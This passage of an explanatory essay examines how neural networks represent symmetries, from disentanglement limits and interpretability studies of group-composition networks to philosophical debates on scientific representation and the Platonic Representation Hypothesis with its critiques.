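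However, a group can often be divided in several ways. In the grid world, "step right" and "step right while changing colour" generate the same transformations as "step right" and "change colour", so a code based on the first pair could meet the definition while mixing position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural division and suggest that a system could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

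### Pictures that look the same after a turn

Some pictures create a different problem because they look the same after a transformation. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, illustrate this with three-pixel pictures. Shifting a typical picture, such as (3,1,0), produces three different pictures. In a disentangled code, one part would encode how far the picture had shifted and the other which picture it was, so the shift part needs three values. But all three shifts of the black picture (0,0,0) are identical, so a function cannot give them different codes.

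The problem with the black picture, which looks the same however far it is moved, also affects pictures that a transformation leaves almost unchanged. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark at one corner, a turn of 120° barely changes the picture, yet the rotation part of the code has to change by a third of a full turn. The smaller the mark, the less the picture changes, but the code must still change by the same amount. Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, in which a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the output. Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous function can give a finite group of transformations its own part of the code for all pictures.

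The theorem rules out a perfect code but still allows a useful approximation. In the researchers' experiments, autoencoders trained on rotated 4s learned a code in which one number mostly controlled rotation. With all ten digits, the effect of rotation spread across the code. The researchers then gave a network each digit's rotation angle and required it to represent rotation with only two numbers of its code. It reconstructed some digits correctly and failed on others. When they trained it on 2,000 simple shapes, it reconstructed many as the wrong shape. They acknowledge that a larger network with more training might do better.

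They propose giving up separate parts and letting each transformation change the whole code through its own operator. Dinh and Deny's network, which recognised digits at unfamiliar angles by undoing their rotation, had such an operator. This definition is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because an unprocessed picture would qualify as a code if the system also had a program for rotating pixels. The program would make that system more than a store of pictures, because the system could apply it to a picture it had never seen turned. The structure of a code may therefore matter less than what the system can do with it.

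### Adding numbers by turning

Clock addition is a good task for studying this because adding a number is a transformation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8, one can turn by 210° and then by 240°, for a total of 450°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 90°, so the answer is 3.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-workers reported that a small transformer trained on a 113-hour clock used this method. It had received the numbers as separate symbols, with no information about their order. Training placed them on circles, coding each angle by its cosine and sine, and the network combined the codes using

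cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and the matching formula for the sine. For 7 and 8, the codes are about (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The formulas give (0, 1), which is the point at 90°.

The network used several circles, and one hour corresponds to a different angle on each. The table shows why this helps. Each candidate answer's score is the cosine of its angular distance from the sum.

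| Candidate for 7 + 8 | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer beats its neighbours by only 0.13 on the first circle alone, but it beats every wrong answer by at least 1 when both circles are used.

A stored list of all 144 sums would obey every symmetry of clock addition, but nothing in the list corresponds to a turn. The network has a code for each turn and combines the codes to get its answer, so it meets a stronger condition than the list does.

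### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks use the same method for any finite group. Its main example is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The network is given two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each transformation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined transformation. In the simplest example for shuffles, each matrix has a single entry, 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. Chughtai and colleagues' method looks up the matrices of the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

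In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the representation for even and odd shuffles and another with 4 × 4 matrices together explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When they removed the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the network's activations, it performed worse than random guessing. Networks that started from different random weights often learned different representations. They concluded that the general method is universal but the choice of representations is not.

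Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that units respond to cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5. Two shuffles done one after the other have this effect exactly when the first moves that card to some place and the second moves the card in that place to place 5.

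A unit can check this by addition. Suppose the five middle places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle contributes the value of the place it moves the card to, and the second contributes minus the value of the place it takes a card from. If both use place 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second takes its card from place 4 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, identify the combined shuffle with no matrix multiplication.

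This account predicted that the network would do better if it used the size of each total and ignored its sign. Any total other than 0 means "no", but the network replaces negative totals with 0, so each unit misses some mismatches. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, the average error measure fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of even and odd shuffles. Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, because the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the result of comparing their matrices.

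*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) connects the two accounts. The 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space just as the shuffles rearrange five cards. The networks' weights contain such sets of points, so a description in terms of matrices and one in terms of where each card goes can refer to the same structure. The networks' outputs were also approximately equivariant in each of the two inputs, although the design did not require it.

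To test their explanation, they turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program ran three times as fast as trying every pair of shuffles and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. Their own explanation is also incomplete or too imprecise for the remaining networks.

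Researchers had a similar dispute about clock addition. Some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 7 and 8, the average lies at 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450° again. The method fails on a circle where the two points are opposite each other, because their average is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to get the answer from other circles.

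*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one procedure. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining circles narrows the possibilities. Similarly, 3 is the only hour on a 12-hour clock that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, so those two remainders identify it. The number of circles the networks used grew only with the logarithm of the number of hours. This account unifies the methods at a general level, but averaging points and adding angles are still different computations.

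*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically how training could produce such codes. Its analysis assumes training on every possible pair, so it addresses which code a network learns, not whether the network can handle unseen pairs.

On all these accounts, the network computes with the structure of the group, which is much stronger evidence that it represents the symmetry than stable answers are. But the tasks favour such a representation because their inputs and correct answers are themselves transformations. An image classifier only has to name the chair, and it can often do so without working out how far the chair has turned.

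### Whether a network can work like a theory

Parts of a network can represent something by carrying information that the network uses. A scientific model represents something in another sense, because scientists use the model to learn about that thing. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) calls the first sense functional and the second relational, and warns that people often confuse them. The circles in a clock network are representations in the functional sense even if no scientist ever looks at them.

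Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic networks fall short in the relational sense. He calls networks generic if they have standard designs that scientists apply to a problem with little use of theory about it. He considers two families of philosophical accounts.

According to substantive accounts, a model represents its target through a relation such as similarity or shared structure. Scientists establish this relation by interpreting parts of the model. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, M stands for the sun's mass, so they can double M to work out what a heavier sun would do. Kieval's second premise is that scientists who use generic networks don't interpret them in a comparable way. A network has millions of weights, no agreed rules say what each one stands for, and its users just read off the prediction.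 On substantive accounts, such a network therefore does not represent its target.

On deflationary accounts, a model can represent a target without any special relation to it, as long as scientists can justifiably use the model to draw conclusions about the target. One of the five conditions that Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord set for this justification is that scientists use background knowledge to interpret elements of the model. Generic networks fail this condition too. Kieval thinks Mauricio Suárez's version might allow us to drop the condition. Without it, though, almost any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another would count as representation.

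Kieval's solution is to let theory enter through the network's design. His example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers made its estimates of distance respect the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. This constraint gives scientists a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the network has learned real structure, even if nobody knows what each weight means. Kieval calls this indirect characterization. By the same reasoning, building rotational symmetry into a network that predicts forces would strengthen the case that it represents molecules.

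The results on interatomic potentials show how weak this reason can be. One potential with exact rotational symmetry got the forces in a sulphur crystal badly wrong, while PET, which does not have the symmetry built in, was among the most accurate. Kieval can accept both cases, because he claims only that a fitting constraint provides some support. But if knowing a network's symmetry supports conclusions about molecules, it is hard to see why the symmetry must come from the design, since researchers can also measure it after training.

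Kieval objects that studying a network's insides after training mainly explains the network, not its target. This is often true, but clock addition is a counterexample. Someone who did not know that adding hours works like turning a wheel could learn it from the network's circles. The orbit-predicting networks whose activations contained the force are a less clear counterexample, because the researchers already knew which force to look for.

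Duede defends the opposing view that a network as a whole can represent its target even if its parts do not. Scientists give its inputs and outputs definite meanings, such as a person's height in centimetres, and the network connects them. He compares networks with lattice gas models of fluids, which move particles between points on a grid in discrete time steps. Real fluids contain no such grid, but the models reproduce their large-scale flow. Duede concludes that networks are highly idealised models, and that scientists have no general reason to think that individual units or weights stand for aspects of the target.

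Emily Sullivan has also compared networks with idealised models. Kieval replies that scientists who use idealised models still interpret the models' parts and reason with them, whereas users of a generic network use it only to calculate. He accepts that the network's predictions represent the target, so the disagreement is partly about whether to apply the word "represent" to the network as well.

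Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, makes a related argument about understanding. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues combined 32 networks, designed with almost no meteorology, into a system that predicted the weather only slightly less well than a leading physical model. Beisbart argues that such a network could give people an understanding of why a storm happened only if it contained an explanation they could recognise, justifiably accept and use. Scientists typically do not know whether it does. He agrees that they can still use networks to find clues for an explanation in a longer investigation.

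These requirements work better for comparing networks with scientific theories, which people write down to interpret and use, than for comparing networks with perception. A person can mentally rotate an object without anyone interpreting their visual system, and Kieval sets aside networks that scientists use as models of the brain. A network could therefore represent rotation as a perceiver does, by computing with it, without giving scientists anything they could use as a theory.

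## The argument that a shared world gives shared invariances

A network, a person and a physical theory can work differently inside and still deal with the same world. Some researchers think that this shared world makes their invariances alike. The argument has four steps, which different authors have defended:

1. The world has symmetries.
2. A system that predicts or recognises things well must respect the symmetries that matter to its task.
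3. Capable learners under similar pressures converge on similar representations.
4. Networks, people and physics therefore come to use the same structure.

Higgins and colleagues come closest to defending the whole argument. They point out that intelligence evolved in a physical world, and that this world also determines which tasks are useful. People need to handle rocks and water, for example, and have words for them, but they have no words for arbitrary regions of space, which they have little use for. Symmetries help physicists pick out what stays the same while the world changes, so Higgins and colleagues suggest that brains and networks would also benefit from representing symmetries.

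### Why symmetry makes learning cheap

Physics may also explain why networks can learn at all. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. A list of the probability that each image shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with thousands or millions of weights can recognise cats. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute this partly to the laws of physics, which tend to produce data with a simple structure.

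Suppose a formula gives the logarithm of the probability of a sound recording, based on the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. If the formula can contain the product of any two pressures, it has about 500,000 coefficients. If each pressure directly affects only its neighbours, a few thousand remain. If the formula is also symmetric under shifts in time, the same coefficients apply at every moment. That leaves three coefficients and a constant: one coefficient for the pressures, one for their squares and one for the products of neighbours.

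A symmetry therefore makes a task easier to learn, but a learner with enough data does not have to respect it exactly. PET, the interatomic potential without built-in rotational symmetry, is about as accurate as comparable potentials that have it. The claim that a successful system "must" respect a symmetry is plausible only if respecting it approximately, on the inputs that actually occur, is enough.

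Photographs are a harder case than air pressures. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple law can produce very complicated data when an observer sees only some of the quantities, but they argue that the world produces a picture in stages. In their simplified example, the choice of cat or dog comes first, then the animal's colour and posture, then the path of the light, and finally the background. They prove that an ideal recogniser can undo such stages one at a time without losing any further information.

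Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that the simplicity of physics explains image recognition, because the functions that networks compute may be complicated and it is unclear how the simple functions of physics would help to recognise a dog. They look for the explanation in the statistics of images instead.

Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much the brightness varied at each level of detail. The variation was roughly proportional to 1/k², where k is the number of light–dark cycles across a given angle of view. Doubling k divides the variation by four at any level of detail, so an enlarged photograph has the same kind of statistics as the original. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz later found a similar regularity in images of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles.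 Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that networks' initially random weights develop correlations of a similar form during training. Batterman and Woodward infer that networks pick up the correlations in their data.

This supports the idea that how the world looks shapes what networks learn. But these statistics stay the same when the scale changes, while the laws of physics do not, because, as Weyl noted, atoms fix an absolute length. A network and a person could therefore share an invariance that physics lacks. A network also cannot tell cats from dogs by these statistics alone, since pictures of very different things share them. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks must also learn relations among three or more pixels at a time.

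### Sixes, nines and chairs

Half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. The turn preserves the shape of the ink and the weight of the card, but people have agreed to read the two orientations as different numbers. A network that treated all rotations of a digit as equivalent would therefore classify digits less accurately than one that had never learned this invariance.

The example does not refute the argument, which requires a system to respect only the symmetries that matter to its task. But people chose the task that determines which symmetries count. Klein's arrow suggests another reply, that the physical symmetry belongs to the relation between the card and the reader. Whether the ink is a 6 depends on which direction the reader treats as up, so it is still a 6 if the card and the reader turn together. A digit classifier, however, receives only the pixels, and turning those alone changes the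 correct answer.

No group of transformations turns one chair into every other chair and nothing else. Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, accepts that everyday categories have no perfectly invariant essence. He starts from a puzzle about abstraction in John Locke's philosophy. People see only particular triangles, each with definite angles and sides, but form a general idea that covers them all. Locke wrote that the triangle in this idea must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for describing an image with contradictory features.

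Buckner's solution, which he calls transformational abstraction, replaces the contradictory image with a region in a space of perceived similarity. At first, distances in this space depend mostly on position, size and angle, so a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. Neuroscientists compare the regions for different categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. A convolutional network smooths them out in stages, because each round of convolution and pooling tolerates more variation than the last. If this works, the two cats end up closer to each other than to the dog.

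This kind of invariance comes in degrees, which fits how people see objects such as chairs, but a graded invariance does not define a symmetry group. If transformational abstraction is what networks and brains have in common, that similarity does not extend to the laws of physics.

Edmund Husserl's objection to earlier empiricists also applies here. Things are alike only in some respect, so a learner that groups them by likeness already needs a way to pick out the right respect. One reply is that size, position and angle are irrelevant to many categories, so a learner could come to discount them in general. It would then have to learn exceptions such as 6 and 9, where angle matters, and most classifiers learn these from human labels.

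### Shortcuts and the number of tasks

A system can also do well on a limited range of inputs without respecting the relevant symmetry. One network learned to classify photographs by the position of an added patch of pixels, and another predicted orbits accurately although the force laws recovered from it varied with the data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) accept that a special-purpose system may use shortcuts, or even representations "detached from reality". They expect shortcuts to disappear as a system takes on more tasks, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.

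In the example of the four-digit strips, a network that only has to report the sum can treat (3,1,0,0) and (2,2,0,0) as the same. If it must also report the largest digit, it has to tell them apart. If it must report that digit's position too, it has to distinguish (3,1,0,0) from its shifted copy (0,3,1,0), so the code from which it computes all three answers cannot be invariant under shifts.

A new task can require a shared code to distinguish inputs it had treated as equivalent, but never requires it to treat more inputs as equivalent. Learning many tasks therefore favours a code that keeps more information and has fewer invariances, which Higgins and colleagues recommend for general intelligence. This is a problem for the argument, because two systems might both arrive at such a code and still share very few invariances except in their final answers, where the task determines what should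 stay the same.

### The hypothesis that networks converge

Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different designs, data and training tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. They call this model "platonic", after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same things. Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because they are trained on many tasks, because larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and because networks tend to learn simple solutions.

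"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those which did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. It also compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks pictures and the language models their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representation of the captions resembled a vision network's representation of the pictures.

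Huh and colleagues measured resemblance by finding each picture's nearest neighbours in one network and its caption's nearest neighbours in the other, then calculating what fraction the two lists had in common. The highest score between language and vision was about 0.16, where 1 means the lists are identical. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, unrelated networks would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The agreement is far above chance, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

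They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. The proof concerns networks that learn which events tend to occur close together in time. The best such network represents two events a and b so that their similarity is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If a dog and a lead each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. The number is the same whether the network sees pictures of the events or reads words for them, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

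The formula suggests how a shared world could produce invariance to viewpoint. Someone walking around a chair sees its different sides in quick succession, so a network trained on that experience should represent them similarly. An upside-down view rarely follows an upright one, so the network should represent those two less similarly. On this account, the degree of invariance depends on how often views occur together, whereas invariance under the group of rotations would hold equally for all angles.

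The proof also requires each event to have exactly one picture and one sentence, neither shared with any other event. Ordinary language violates this condition, because "a chair" describes a chair seen from any side. Invariance matters in exactly these cases, where many different inputs get one response. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and found that more detailed captions made language models and vision networks more alike.

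### Testing convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores by chance. Wide layers produce many numbers for each picture, which raises the score even for unrelated networks. Depth raises it further, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

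To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and recalculated the best match many times. They then set a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose that a small pair of networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The calibrated scores are 0.125 and about 0.118, so the apparent increase with size has gone.

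They tested 204 pairs, each consisting of a language model and a vision network, on 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all the pictures | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape of the two sets of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
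| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which pictures are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable networks still matched more closely in which items they placed near each other, but most of the trend towards similar overall structure disappeared. The distances between neighbouring items also did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge only on which things are near which.

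Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall structure converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they use near or distant pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

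In 2025 Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions, which are separate patterns of variation in a network's activations, from vision networks with different designs and training tasks. The dimensions that recurred across networks best matched brain scans of people looking at photographs. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its measured similarity to the brain.

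*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar result for 162 networks. The most universal dimensions mainly separated kinds of object. They predicted people's similarity judgements, and activity in an object-recognition area of the monkey brain, better than dimensions specific to one network. But the network-specific dimensions, which related more to low-level visual properties, contributed just as much to each network's overall pattern of similarities. So networks can share dimensions for kinds of object and still differ in much of what they represent.

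*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found evidence that different people's brains share a code with a very large number of dimensions, many more than ten, and that standard methods overlook most of them. A network could therefore match the brain well on a standard measure while lacking most of what human brains share.

### High scores with different equivalence classes

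None of these similarity scores tests invariance directly, because they compare networks on a fixed set of ordinary pictures without transforming the pictures. In the invented example below, each network represents a picture by a single number.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 4 |
| Chair | 10 | 10 |
| Stool | 12 | 11 |
| Upside-down chair | 9 | 3 |

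For the first four pictures, both networks pair the dog with the wolf and the chair with the stool, so their nearest-neighbour score is a perfect 1. The upside-down chair is nearest to the chair in network A but to the wolf in network B. A test set without that picture would not reveal the difference.

Feather's experiments suggest that the problem is real, because networks that agreed on natural photographs had idiosyncratic invariances that appeared only in specially made pictures. Defenders of convergence could reply that those networks were smaller and less capable than today's, and that such differences should shrink as networks improve. Reznik found no such reduction with size or accuracy, but tested only adversarially trained networks, so the reply may still be right about networks trained on many more tasks.

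*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of the same worry, known as the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, something has to determine whether it represents dogs or "dogs or foxes at dusk". Similarity between two networks' states would not settle which of these they represent. The paper suggests examining how a network uses its representations in tasks.

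### Agreement that people put there

Even real agreement need not come from the world, because networks learn from data that people made. Camera makers choose colour filters to suit the three types of cone in human eyes, so cameras record many lights that people cannot tell apart as nearly the same colour. A network trained on photographs inherits these human invariances from the camera. Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on text or on photographs arranged colours roughly as people perceive them. People wrote the text and designed the cameras, so this result is weak evidence that the arrangement comes from the world.

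Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often want systems that reason or perform as people do, and may discard designs that don't. Available computer hardware favours some designs over others. Both influences could make networks more alike even if there are other successful ways to represent the world.

The comparisons with monkeys weaken this objection, since monkeys do not learn from captions or labelled photographs. In one experiment that Higgins and colleagues review, researchers compared single cells in the face-recognition areas of monkeys' brains with units in a network trained without labels to separate the ways in which faces vary. Individual cells closely matched individual units, and matched them better than they matched units in networks trained to classify faces. The researchers could reconstruct pictures of faces that the monkeys had seen from the activity of only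 twelve cells. Human labels cannot explain this similarity, although the researchers still chose the pictures. Also, variation in the shape of a face is not a symmetry of physical law.

Other results suggest that the training task matters. The comparison of 162 vision networks included the Taskonomy family, networks each trained on a single task using pictures of building interiors. Their dimensions were unusually specific to each network. Within the family, tasks about meaning, such as recognising objects, produced more universal dimensions than tasks about geometry. One might expect the opposite if the geometry of the world were the main cause of convergence. The limited range of pictures and tasks may explain the low overall agreement, but it does not as easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

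The physical experiments have a similar problem. When a network is trained on simulated orbits or quantum-mechanical calculations, a symmetry it learns could come from the theory used to produce the data, whether or not the world has that symmetry. Lemos's network learned from the real solar system, but its designers had built the symmetries into it.
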